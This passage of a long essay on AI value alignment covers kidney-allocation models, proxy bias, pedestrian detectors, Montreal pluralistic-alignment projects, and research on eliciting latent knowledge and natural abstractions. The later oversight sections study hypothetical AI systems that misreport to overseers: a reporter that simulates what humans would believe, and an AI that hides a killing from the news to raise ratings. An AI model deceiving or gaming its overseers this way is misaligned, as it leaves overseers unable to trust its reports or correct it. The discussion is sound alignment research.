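In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), who include three of the kidney exchange researchers, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which patients should get a kidney and why. Twelve of the 20 considered dependents relevant, compared with 18 of the 100 people who had to think of traits for themselves. The groups are too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a survey that relies on memory will leave out traits people would accept on reflection.

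The interviews also cast doubt on the weighted sum, which many models of moral judgement use. In such a model, each additional dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score. One participant saw a large difference between having no children and having one, but declined to treat two as more important than one, because the suffering would be enormous either way. No single weight on the number of children can express this, because a weight of zero ignores the first child and any positive weight also counts the second. An engineer could fix this by replacing the number with a yes-or-no feature, "has dependents", but would first have to know that the participant thought this way.

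Half of the participants applied thresholds or other transformations to the patients' features. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others counted only young children, so the importance of one feature depended on another. One participant compared the two patients' expected years of life first and considered dependents only if those numbers were close.

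Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their decisions, and some said that more information might change them. A model trained on their first answers would not reflect these changes or this uncertainty.

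A weighted sum might still predict most choices, since a participant who counts dependents as yes or no will often choose the same patient as one who counts each child. Keswani and colleagues didn't measure how often such a model would be wrong. When they showed participants five possible descriptions of their reasoning, many picked the one that involved giving weights to features, though they couldn't say what the weights were. The interviews show that weighted sums misdescribe how some people think, which matters if the model's decision has to be justified to a patient.

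People can also mean different things by the same feature. Eight participants used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. If two patients were 30 and 60 but would gain the same number of years from a transplant, these participants should have no preference between them. Someone who thinks the young deserve a longer turn should still prefer the 30-year-old. Freedman and colleagues' survey can't separate these views, because it gave patients' ages but not their life expectancies. A ban on weighing age might still allow a machine to consider life expectancy, but it would rule out favoring patients because they are younger.

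### How an excluded trait keeps its influence

Traits are often correlated, so removing one from a list leaves others that carry much of the same information. Suppose 100 patients need a kidney and 50 kidneys are available. Half of the patients are 30 years old and half are 70. In the younger group, 45 patients have a job, compared with 5 in the older group.

| How the kidneys are allocated | To 30-year-olds | To 70-year-olds |
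|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 25 | 25 |
| To people with jobs first | 45 | 5 |
| To younger people first | 50 | 0 |

A hospital that bans the use of age and puts people with jobs first still gives 90% of its kidneys to the young. The younger group gets 20 more kidneys than it would in a lottery, compared with 25 more if the hospital used age openly. Because of the ban, the five older people with jobs get kidneys that would otherwise have gone to the five younger people without jobs.

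A model can end up favouring people for a trait that nobody intended it to weigh. Suppose doctors always chose the younger patients and never considered jobs, but 45 of the 50 patients with jobs received a kidney, compared with only 5 of the 50 without. If an engineer deletes age from the records and trains a model to imitate the doctors, the model will learn to favour people with jobs, because having a job is now the best available predictor of the doctors' choices.

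The engineer could delete patients' jobs from the data too, but the years a patient would gain from a transplant also depend on age, and most of Keswani and colleagues' participants thought those years should count. Someone therefore has to decide which age-related features there is good enough reason to keep. An auditor also needs to know patients' ages to measure how much age still influences decisions, so a hospital may have to keep a trait in its records even after excluding it from its decisions.

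Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions, and most participants did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority. The researchers concede that this "leaves open the possibility of more subtle and hidden forms of bias".

Personal traits can also affect a decision through predictions of harm. Suppose a collision at a certain speed would kill 10% of 30-year-olds and 40% of 70-year-olds. A car that must hit one of two people of these ages, and that minimises expected deaths, will steer towards the younger person even if it places no value on age. Its designers could make it treat the two alike by using the average risk, 25%, for everyone. But if the car then chose between them at random, expected deaths would be 0.25 instead of 0.10. Rule 9 lists physical constitution among the forbidden traits, which suggests that the commission would accept this increase, although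 the rule also allows programming that reduces injuries.

### Detectors that miss children more often

A car can treat people differently before it makes any decision about them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian-detection programs on four collections of images. On average, the share of pedestrians they failed to detect was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. It was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of program and image collection.

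Size is probably a large part of the explanation, since both children and undetected pedestrians tended to take up less of the image. A 1.2 m child 20 m away appears as tall as a 1.8 m adult 30 m away. If a program could detect people only above that apparent height, the car would be 10 m closer to the child than to the adult at detection, a delay of about 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. Height in the image then works as a proxy for age, though nobody chose it as one. Posture and partly hidden bodies may also matter, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines detectors for unfairness related to both.

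We can compare this gap with the preferences in the Moral Machine. Suppose a car must hit either a child or an adult, and its software obeys the German rule perfectly. If it detects both people or neither, it chooses at random. If it detects only one, it steers towards the space that seems empty. Suppose also that it misses the child 40% of the time and the adult 20% of the time, independently.

| What the car detects | Probability | Chance of hitting the child |
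|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 50% |
| Only the adult | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 100% |
| Only the child | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0% |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 50% |

The car hits the child 0.24 + 0.32 + 0.04 = 60% of the time and the adult 40% of the time. The difference, 20 percentage points, equals the difference between the miss rates, and this holds for any two miss rates under these assumptions. This car would favour adults, whereas the public wanted cars to favour the young and the German commission wanted them to ignore age.

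Such dilemmas are rare, but the gap also matters whenever a car has to detect a child in time to brake. Its size on real roads is uncertain because the tests used camera images, while many driverless cars also have radar and lidar, and newer detectors may do better. Still, a manufacturer could comply with a ban on weighing personal traits while its cars put children at greater risk, because failing to detect someone isn't the same as giving them a lower weight.

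A regulator who wanted to close the gap would need test images labeled with each pedestrian's age, the trait that rule 9 excludes from the car's choice. The regulator would have to set a maximum miss rate for each group as well as limit the difference between the rates, because a manufacturer could meet a limit on the difference alone with a detector that missed more adults.

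## Rating public spaces in Montreal with one list of criteria for everyone

Researchers in Montreal asked residents what makes a public space good for everyone and collected 634 concepts, including lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Nobody can rate thousands of pictures on that many scales, so researchers and residents cut the list to six criteria, and every rater used the same six. This was a more practical reason for leaving things out than the German commission's, which removed traits from a car's decisions because it thought they must never count.

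The project is part of pluralistic alignment, the research on how to design AI for people with different values without averaging those values into one.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. Suppose residents ask a chatbot whether a city square should stay open all night, and 60% of them think it should. Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot sets out every reasonable answer, so residents read the case for each side. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.) Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective set by the user or the situation. A nurse who walks home at 3 a.m. might get a yes, and a neighbour who can't sleep might get a no. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as the population does, so about 60% of people who ask get a yes.

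Researchers have made progress on all three. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several perspectives. An earlier method did this by combining a main model with models of particular communities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two sets of survey questions that developers widely use to compare a model's answers with a population's.

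In each form, though, someone has to choose the criteria in advance. An Overton-pluralistic model needs a definition of "reasonable", and a steerable model needs a list of attributes to steer by. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a test from six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority, each at seven levels. There are 7⁶ = 117,649 possible profiles, but none can show that a person cares most about beauty. The method can handle other values if someone defines them first.

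Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a way to make a language model answer as a particular group would, such as the people of one country. A model guesses how the group would answer a set of survey questions, and a program searches for the guesses that best predict one another. These guesses serve as examples in the prompt. With them, a model chose the most common answer in an international survey 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey results. The method improved results substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve them significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and made them worse for Brazil. Even a perfect score would cover only the survey's questions, which people in Turkey might not have thought to ask.

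*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences between options as a stand-in for values. The Montreal researchers began by asking people what they cared about.

### From 634 concepts to one winner

*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations, including a women's centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and a Congolese community centre. The researchers wanted to improve the pictures of public spaces that Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, produces from written descriptions. Residents could use such pictures to show planners what they want, if the generator draws the things they care about.

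In six workshops, 28 people compared photographs of existing places and described their reactions, which produced the 634 concepts. The team merged these into 35, which participants then ranked and refined until six remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Each criterion is broad. Accessibility, for example, includes lifts, ramps, tactile markings and clear signs, so the same scale covers someone who needs a ramp and someone who needs tactile markings.

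Eighteen participants compared pairs of generated images. For each pair they saw three of the six criteria, and for each criterion they could move a slider towards the better image or leave it in the middle. The team had first tried showing all six, but people found this too hard. The dataset has 37,710 comparisons across 13,462 images, with 35,510 for training and 2,200 for testing.

The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, makes a model more likely to produce the preferred image in each pair and less likely to produce the other. It needs one winner per pair, but each annotator had given up to three answers, so Mushkani and colleagues took a majority vote. Each vote counted a single annotator's answers on different criteria, so it could overrule her main concern even if nobody disagreed with her. Suppose a wheelchair user compares a pretty square with steps, on the left, with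 a plainer one with a ramp, on the right.

| Criterion | Slider | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.1 towards the left | left |
| Invitingness | 0.1 towards the left | left |
| Accessibility | 1.0 towards the right | right |

The left image wins by two votes to one, so training pushes the generator towards squares with steps. Averaging the three sliders instead would have favoured the image with the ramp by 0.27.

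Training improved the pictures. In the test comparisons, participants preferred the new model's image about 700 times and the original model's about 300 times, and they gave a neutral answer about 1,100 times. The new images had clearer paths and better seating, but they didn't reliably include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. In one example, a version trained only on accessibility drew more stairs in response to a request for a shopping mall with ramps.

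The size of the improvement depends on how one counts the neutral answers. The new model won 70% of the comparisons in which people had a preference, but only about a third of all comparisons. If a neutral answer counts as half a win, it won about 60%.

A neutral answer can also mean different things. The instructions told annotators to use the middle of the slider if both images suited a criterion equally well or if neither did. A wheelchair user would therefore give the same answer for two squares with good ramps and for two squares she couldn't enter. Neutral answers were more common for inclusivity and diversity, and participants said that subtle or symbolic signs of these were hard to see in a picture. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that covers the project, treats neutral answers as worth preserving because they may reflect ambiguity, trade-offs or conflicts of value.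 The dataset includes them, but they weren't used in training. Separate buttons for "both work", "neither works" and "can't tell from the picture" would have distinguished many of the meanings that the slider merged.

The instructions removed another feature by telling annotators to disregard any people in the space. This is defensible because people, unlike benches, aren't something a city can build. But the project's own definition of safety includes an active presence as one of its signs, and that may matter more than the paving to someone walking alone at night.

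Participants with mobility difficulties generally gave lower scores for accessibility and safety than others did. A single model learned from everyone's comparisons, so it can't draw a square differently for them than for other people. Mushkani and colleagues suggest adding personal layers to a shared model in future. They report that two people who joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference for either model. Perhaps those who helped settle the criteria were more likely to see an improvement, but two people are too few to tell.

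### Sixty places and 45,000 photographs

In a second project, *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) collected ratings of real streets. They interviewed 28 residents, 12 of whom then scored 60 locations on 20 streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. The researchers averaged the scores within six groups, such as elderly women and people with impaired mobility, and trained a model to predict each group's scores from a photograph. The model then rated about 45,000 street photographs from around the city in two days.

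No panel of residents could do that. The model also gives each image 28 scores, four for each group and four for the ratings participants agreed on after discussion. A planner can therefore find streets that suit young men but not people with impaired mobility, a difference that a single average would hide.

However, the 12 raters were spread across six groups, an average of two per group. Two raters had impaired mobility, and their opinions were used to map how inclusive Montreal is for everyone with impaired mobility. The model's accuracy is also hard to judge. It explained 89% of the variation in scores on its test images, but the 15,000 images for training and testing came from the same 60 locations. Each location supplied 250 images, all with the same scores, so a model could do well by recognising places from its training images. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*,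 declines to treat the 89% figure as evidence that the model would work elsewhere.

Before the model rated anything, software labelled the pixels in each photograph, and the researchers discarded the labels for people, vehicles, bicycles, roads and sky as irrelevant. Yet older residents had complained about fast cars, and LGBTQ2+ participants had said they valued lively streets at night. A photograph can't show how fast a car is going, but without the vehicle labels the model has little information about whether there is any traffic.

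The model also seems to have changed what "inclusive" means. Participants' inclusivity scores were about as closely correlated with accessibility (0.55) as with aesthetics (0.54). In the model's citywide scores, inclusivity was more closely correlated with aesthetics (0.64) than with accessibility (0.51). Part of the difference may be because the model rated many streets that the participants didn't. If the change in meaning is real, an attractive street with a step at every door could get a higher inclusivity score than the people who use it would expect.

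A group's average can hide disagreements too. In the interviews, some people found police presence reassuring, while others felt excluded by it. Averaging their safety ratings would make the police look irrelevant, even though "police visible" could be a useful feature for both groups if it had a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other.

### Plural answers from fixed categories

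Mushkani, first author on both studies, argues from them that a model can offer several viewpoints, adapt to its user or match a population and still rely on a fixed ontology. A chatbot could discuss a new square from ten perspectives and in all ten treat accessibility as something a photograph can show. He calls variety in the answers "outcome pluralism". Under "procedural pluralism", the people affected also have authority over the categories, the evidence and the rules for combining judgements.

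He calls the failure "ontological flattening", and his diagnosis requires four conditions:

1. The original concept depends on context or history, or people dispute it.
2. The system turns it into a restricted category, proxy, aggregation rule or target.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears, counts as noise or becomes unavailable to later users.
4. The people affected have no meaningful power to challenge or revise this choice, before or after the system is in use.

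Flattening differs from bias, which people usually measure against an existing set of labels. A map could apply its definition of "safe" perfectly in every district and still flatten the concept if residents dispute the definition and can't change it.

Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to compress information. He considers this legitimate if the system's scope is limited, its makers record their reasons, the alternatives and any dissent, and the people affected can appeal or seek a revision. Germany's ban on weighing age in a crash deliberately discards information, but it meets this standard fairly well because the government published its reasons and parliament can change the law.

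People clearly dispute what safety and inclusivity mean, and training the image model reduced both to one winner per pair. A researcher with the dataset can recover the neutral answers and the separate criteria, but someone with only the trained model can't. Residents helped choose the six criteria, but it is less clear who may revise them now, and Mushkani describes the evidence on long-term control of his cases as partial or unknown. The model therefore seems to meet the first three conditions, while the fourth remains open.

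His evidence is illustrative, as he says. All three cases come from his own research, and he acknowledges that choosing them for their relevance risks confirming his theory. He also interviewed 11 experts, but used the interviews to refine his concepts. In the third case, 12 people described 100 urban scenes along 30 dimensions, and seven AI models attempted the same task. On some dimensions the people disagreed more than chance would predict, so the models had no stable answer to match. The cases make flattening a plausible mechanism, but they can't show how common it is or how much harm it does.

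### Asking people what they attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start from the features people attend to when they choose well. Like Aronowitz, they treat a value as partly a matter of what someone notices.

The method begins with a difficult question that an AI model might receive. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks the participant what the AI should consider when it answers. If she replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice she has made, or about someone she admires and what that person paid attention to. It then sets aside criteria that are merely practical. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but she values being able to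 talk intimately there.

The interview ends with a card that lists what the participant attends to. A person who starts from "pro-choice" might end with a card about encouraging the girl to decide for herself without pushing any other agenda.

Participants next read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies. The resulting network is called a moral graph. To find the leading values, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm first designed for web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from values that rank highly. Suppose four values have arrows to A, A has an arrow to D, and two other values have arrows to E. E has twice as many arrows as D, but with PageRank's usual settings D scores about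 1.75 times as high, because its one arrow comes from the highly ranked A.

In a trial, 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, produced a graph of 85 values connected by 100 arrows. The median participant needed 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's final position was fair. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can bring out relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

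The graph keeps many more distinctions than Montreal's six criteria, and it records where each value applies. But GPT-4 helped produce almost everything, including the cards, the contexts and the stories. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias. A simple check would be to show other participants equally persuasive stories with the changes reversed. If they approved of those as well, the arrows would be weak evidence that one value is wiser than another.

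In 2024 the team was training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether people would prefer it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) develops the approach into "thick models of value". These are structured descriptions of values that both AI systems and institutions could use, so that a citizen's value keeps its meaning when it is used to make a decision. This is still largely a research programme.

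### Two people and three features

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their method can't settle conflicts in which one side has to lose. Public spaces produce many of these, because a city builds one square for everybody. Suppose it can afford only two of three improvements to a square: step-free access, seating and lighting. Claire walks with a frame and needs step-free access, which she values at 5 points, and seating, which she values at 2. Samir waits for a bus there after his evening shift and needs lighting, which he values at 5 points, and seating, which he values at 2.

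| Design | Claire's score | Samir's score |
|---|---|---|
| Step-free access and seating | 7 | 2 |
| Seating and lighting | 2 | 7 |
| Step-free access and lighting | 5 | 5 |

Keeping only the feature they share can leave both Claire and Samir worse off, even though it sounds like a fair compromise. Seating is the only feature they both want, and a system that represents only seating rejects the third design because it has none. The system has no reason to prefer either of the other two designs. If it picks one at random, Claire and Samir each get 4.5 points on average, which is less than each would get from the third design.

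If the system keeps all three features, its abstraction is sufficient for both people, so it can find the third design. It still needs a rule for choosing among the designs. Here the third design has both the highest total and the best result for the worse-off person. But if seating were worth 4 points to each person, the first two designs would each total 13 and the third only 10, although the third would still be best for the worse-off person.

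Giving each person a separate model works well for things that people use alone. A route-planning app could learn Claire's features and Samir's separately, as a household robot can with its users. For the square, which people share, Claire's model recommends the first design and Samir's recommends the second. Claire's model has no feature for lighting, so it can't show her that the design she prefers would be poorly lit for Samir.

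If Claire and Samir meet, they can change the list. Samir might explain that he needs a seat only because the bus is often late. The third design plus a single bench at the bus stop would then give him everything he wanted, and a bench is cheaper than seating for a whole square. But the outcome depends on who comes to the meeting. If the meeting is during Samir's shift, no one may mention lighting. In Montreal's street project, only 12 of the 28 interviewees went on to the group sessions.

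Keeping everyone's features also takes more computation as more people join. Each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of possible states, so 20 features make 1,048,576 states. If each of Montreal's criteria were a yes/no feature, the final six would make 64 states, the intermediate 35 about 34 billion, and the original 634 concepts a number with 191 digits.

The task is easier than these figures suggest for a system that uses a weighted sum, since it can score a million states with just 20 weights. But features often interact. A ramp, for example, is of little use if it leads to a locked gate. Adding a weight for every pair of features takes 190 more weights for 20 features and 200,661 more for 634. People can handle far fewer features, and Montreal's annotators reached their limit with six criteria on the screen.

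### Who should set the categories

Somebody therefore has to shorten the list. Mushkani wants the people affected to have authority over what is cut, as well as supplying ratings. LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar view through economics in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He compares an AI system to an agent who acts on other people's behalf, as a manager does for shareholders. Different people want different things from the agent, and those who bear the effects are often least able to correct it. He concludes that aligning AI is a matter of governance and that affected communities need ways to contest a system's objectives.

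People can usually appeal a score only on the criteria the system uses. If a map gives a square 3 out of 4 for accessibility, a resident can argue that it deserves a 2. But if she avoids the square because men harass her there, and the map has no category for harassment, she has no score to correct. Mushkani and Koseki list experiences of harassment among the things their model has trouble capturing.

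Mushkani distinguishes consulting residents from giving them the right to define a category, stop the publication of a map or have a named official answer an objection. A workshop doesn't necessarily give them any of these rights, so they may speak at length without changing anything.

Such rights take time and money. The image project took two years, and each annotator was asked to make about 750 comparisons per batch, which took around four hours. A city can't repeat this for every program it buys. Mushkani recognises the burden and says authorities should pay participants, provide translations and limit the questions. Giving anyone the right to report a missing category and get a reply from an official would take less time and money, and might achieve a good deal.

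Residents can have authority over which criteria belong on the list without having authority over technical limits, and this weakens the objection that they lack expertise. An engineer knows how steep a ramp can safely be, and a vote among residents wouldn't improve the figure. But the people who use the ramp know that it ices over in January, which is a reason to let them decide whether ice belongs on the list.

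A more troubling problem is that one group could capture the process. Shopkeepers, for example, could fill a meeting and have "people sleeping on benches" added as a sign of danger. The moral graph offers some protection, because describing what you pay attention to in your own choices is harder than repeating a slogan. But Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that it protects against sincere participants, not malicious ones. Mushkani would rule out any definition of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a risk. This seems right, but it means someone must have authority over the residents' categories as well. He wants those decisions to be public, with reasons and a way to appeal.

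Local control also conflicts with common standards. If each borough defined accessibility for itself, the city couldn't compare boroughs, and Claire couldn't rely on the label when she crossed from one to the next. The city could reduce this problem by having surveyors record step heights, light levels and the number of benches in the same way everywhere, and letting each group build its own index from the results. Claire and Samir could then disagree about whether a square is inclusive while using the same data. The surveyors' list would still be an abstraction, and no index could include features they hadn't recorded.

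The case for giving residents authority is strongest for disputed labels such as "safe" and "inclusive", especially on streets that people can't avoid, and weakest for physical quantities that have an established method of measurement. Mushkani has proposed a framework for auditing how much power participants have, but he says there is no evidence yet that it improves outcomes. As a test, a city could rate some districts with a fixed list and others with one that residents can amend, then ask people with different needs to walk the streets and count the barriers each list missed.

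## An overseer who sees only what the AI reports

An overseer is a person or body that checks what an AI system does and can correct it. Overseers often can't observe a situation directly, as a Montreal resident can when she doubts a map's score for her local square and goes to look at it. If an AI runs a power grid, its overseer may depend on the AI's own account of what is happening, much as a blind person may depend on an image description. In that case, the AI chooses which features its overseer uses to judge it.

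*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this problem through a thought experiment. An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People judge the AI's plans by looking at the camera images it predicts. Suppose a thief will take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked this out, but the predicted image still appears to show the diamond in place.

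The camera image looks the same whether the diamond is in place or only a photograph of it is, and the diamond's owner values these two states very differently. The image is therefore not a sufficient abstraction for her. The AI's internal model contains the information that distinguishes the two states, which researchers call latent knowledge because the overseer can't observe it. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a LessWrong post, describes the problem as how to train a model to report what it knows about events the camera doesn't show.

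### Two reporters with the same marks

An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a part of the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for the training cases. This training could produce an honest reporter, which answers from the AI's internal model, or a human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the image.

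| What happens | Camera image | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Answer people mark as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | diamond | no | yes | yes |

Both reporters get full marks if the training data contains only cases like the first two, but if it also contains cases like the third, the honest reporter loses marks for telling the truth. With 1,000 training cases, 10 of which fool the people who mark them, the honest reporter scores 990 and the human simulator scores 1,000. Adding more data of the same kind widens the gap.

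Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general versions of both points. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the AI's own best guess. Write Y for the fact in question, o for what the AI observes and Pr for probability according to the AI's model. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

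Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o).

An AI that reads weather reports with no measurement of sunshine can therefore be honest about whether the sun shone and still be wrong.

Their first result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally on the training objective in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. Their second is that training may produce a simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as she would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of programs as working or faulty. An AI trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether a program works or whether the engineer would think it works. These predictions differ only when a program has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and those are the faults she most needs to hear about.

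The second result shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Training might favour the honest reporter if predicting people's conclusions takes extra computation, or the simulator if the AI's internal model is very hard to translate into answers. The result also applies only to training methods that evaluate an AI only by its behaviour, so a method that inspects its internal workings could do better. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers think in terms of the same variables. The question about the diamond then always refers to something the AI represents, which may not be true of everything people care about.

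### The pointers problem

The researcher John Wentworth dropped that assumption in his essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, cars and friends, which they don't observe directly but infer from light and sound. In a statistical model of a person's mind, these things are therefore latent variables. People care about the things themselves, not just their impressions of them. Someone wants her friends to be happy rather than only look happy, and she may care about people she will never meet. Her concepts seem to her to point to things in the world. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, those concepts correspond to in the world or in an AI's model of it.

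In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible futures and asks her to rank them. Some futures include a mass killing in a country that gets little attention. Suppose she would take 100 points off any future with the killing, and that the AI's actions have small drawbacks that she can see.

| What the AI does | Visible cost | Does the killing happen? | Do the pictures show it? | Her rating | Her real score |
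|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | yes | yes | −100 | −100 |
| Prevents the killing | 5 | no | no | −5 | −5 |
| Keeps it out of the news | 1 | yes | no | −1 | −101 |

An AI that maximises her ratings keeps the killing out of the news, which is the worst of the three options by her own values. Asking her to rank the actions instead of the pictures wouldn't reliably help, because she can't predict all their consequences. She may also lack the concepts to understand an action, as someone from an earlier century would if an AI proposed genetic engineering.

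An honest reporter would solve this example if the AI had a concept that matched "killing". Wentworth thinks some human concepts have no match. Someone might care whether ghosts are happy, but an AI with an accurate model of the world would have no variable for ghosts. It could apply that person's values only by adopting their model, which would make its predictions worse. An AI is more likely to share the concept of a tree, because examining one tree teaches you about others, which gives even an alien mind a reason to recognise the pattern.

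In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that a very capable AI will know what people mean by their words, so people can identify the matching concepts by describing them in English. Wentworth answered that the AI also has to act on what people mean. If its reward depends on his pressing a button, it might design him a fusion generator with side effects that he would notice only after pressing it. The reader replied that this is a separate problem about motivation, not about ghosts. That reply is reasonable for words like "tree", but another reader pointed out that an AI and a person might use "fusion generator" for different abstractions. The AI's concept might cover only the most efficient way to produce fusion, while the person's includes safety.

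A reviewer objected that the essay treats people as having one fixed model of the world, even though they learn. The reviewer's alternative attaches a person's values to a basic picture of the world. Each more detailed theory comes with a rule, ι, that translates its states into that picture. A detailed state s then gets the score r(ι(s)), where r is the person's reward function for the basic picture. The rule ι is an abstraction, and it is sufficient for that person by construction, because any two states it merges get the same score. This explains how someone's values could survive a change of theory, but an AI would still have to learn r and ι from that person.

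A third objection was that what happens to a value when its object turns out not to exist depends on the person, so no outside formula should decide it. Masha, the former believer, had to work out for herself what to do with the distinction between meat and dairy. Wentworth agreed that cases like ghosts need something like this, but he expected a general method to work for most concepts because he thinks they come from the world itself.

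### Natural abstractions

His view, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the structure of the world leads different minds to the same abstractions. It is probably the strongest answer to whose abstraction should count. If he is right, people and AI systems would mostly arrive at the same concepts, and it would matter less who chose them.

The standard example is a container of gas. Nobody can track all its molecules, but you can estimate the temperature from the gas in any one corner. Once you know the temperature, knowing more about that corner barely helps you predict the opposite one. So any mind that wants to predict one part of the gas from a distant part has a reason to represent temperature.

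Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about two agents with different models of the same world. The first agent uses a latent variable Λ, such as temperature, and wants a guarantee that she can translate the second agent's variable into it. The theorem requires three conditions:

1. Agreement. The two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.
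2. Mediation. Each agent's variable explains the whole connection between the parts. For someone who already knows the variable, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
3. Redundancy. Either part is enough to work out the first agent's variable: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets the last two conditions is a natural latent. If Λ is a natural latent, the second agent's variable always contains enough information to calculate it. Redundancy means that both parts carry the information in Λ, and mediation means that the second agent's variable contains any information the parts share.

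Given the first two conditions, redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. The second agent could use X₁ as its variable, since someone who knows all of X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by hearing about X₁ again. Λ must therefore be calculable from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂.

The theorem still applies if its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results usually agree. After seeing one, she has an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the first batch's result.

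But natural latents don't always exist, and the redundancy requirement excludes many things people care about. In a photo of a glass of lemonade, almost any patch of the drink shows its colour, but only one small patch shows the wasp on the rim. Nobody can infer the wasp from the rest of the picture, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another mind's variables include it. The same goes for a scratch on the diamond. Even when two agents share a natural latent, they still have to learn which words refer to it.

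### Evidence that networks converge

The theorem shows when translation must be possible, but not whether real AI systems have learned translatable concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find them.

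A network represents an input as a list of numbers. Huh and colleagues compared the representations of vision models and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and caption, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score was the average fraction of these neighbours that belonged to the same pairs, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement.

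Model size can inflate some measures of similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that longer lists of numbers can look similar even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. The team shuffled the pairings to measure the score expected by chance, then corrected for it, and most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

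The agreement also looks weaker in a larger collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections. With so many candidates, a vision model might match a photo of a car to a photo of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption to a caption about the same model of car. Both choices are sensible, just as Ruth and Omar can each defend the way they group routes.

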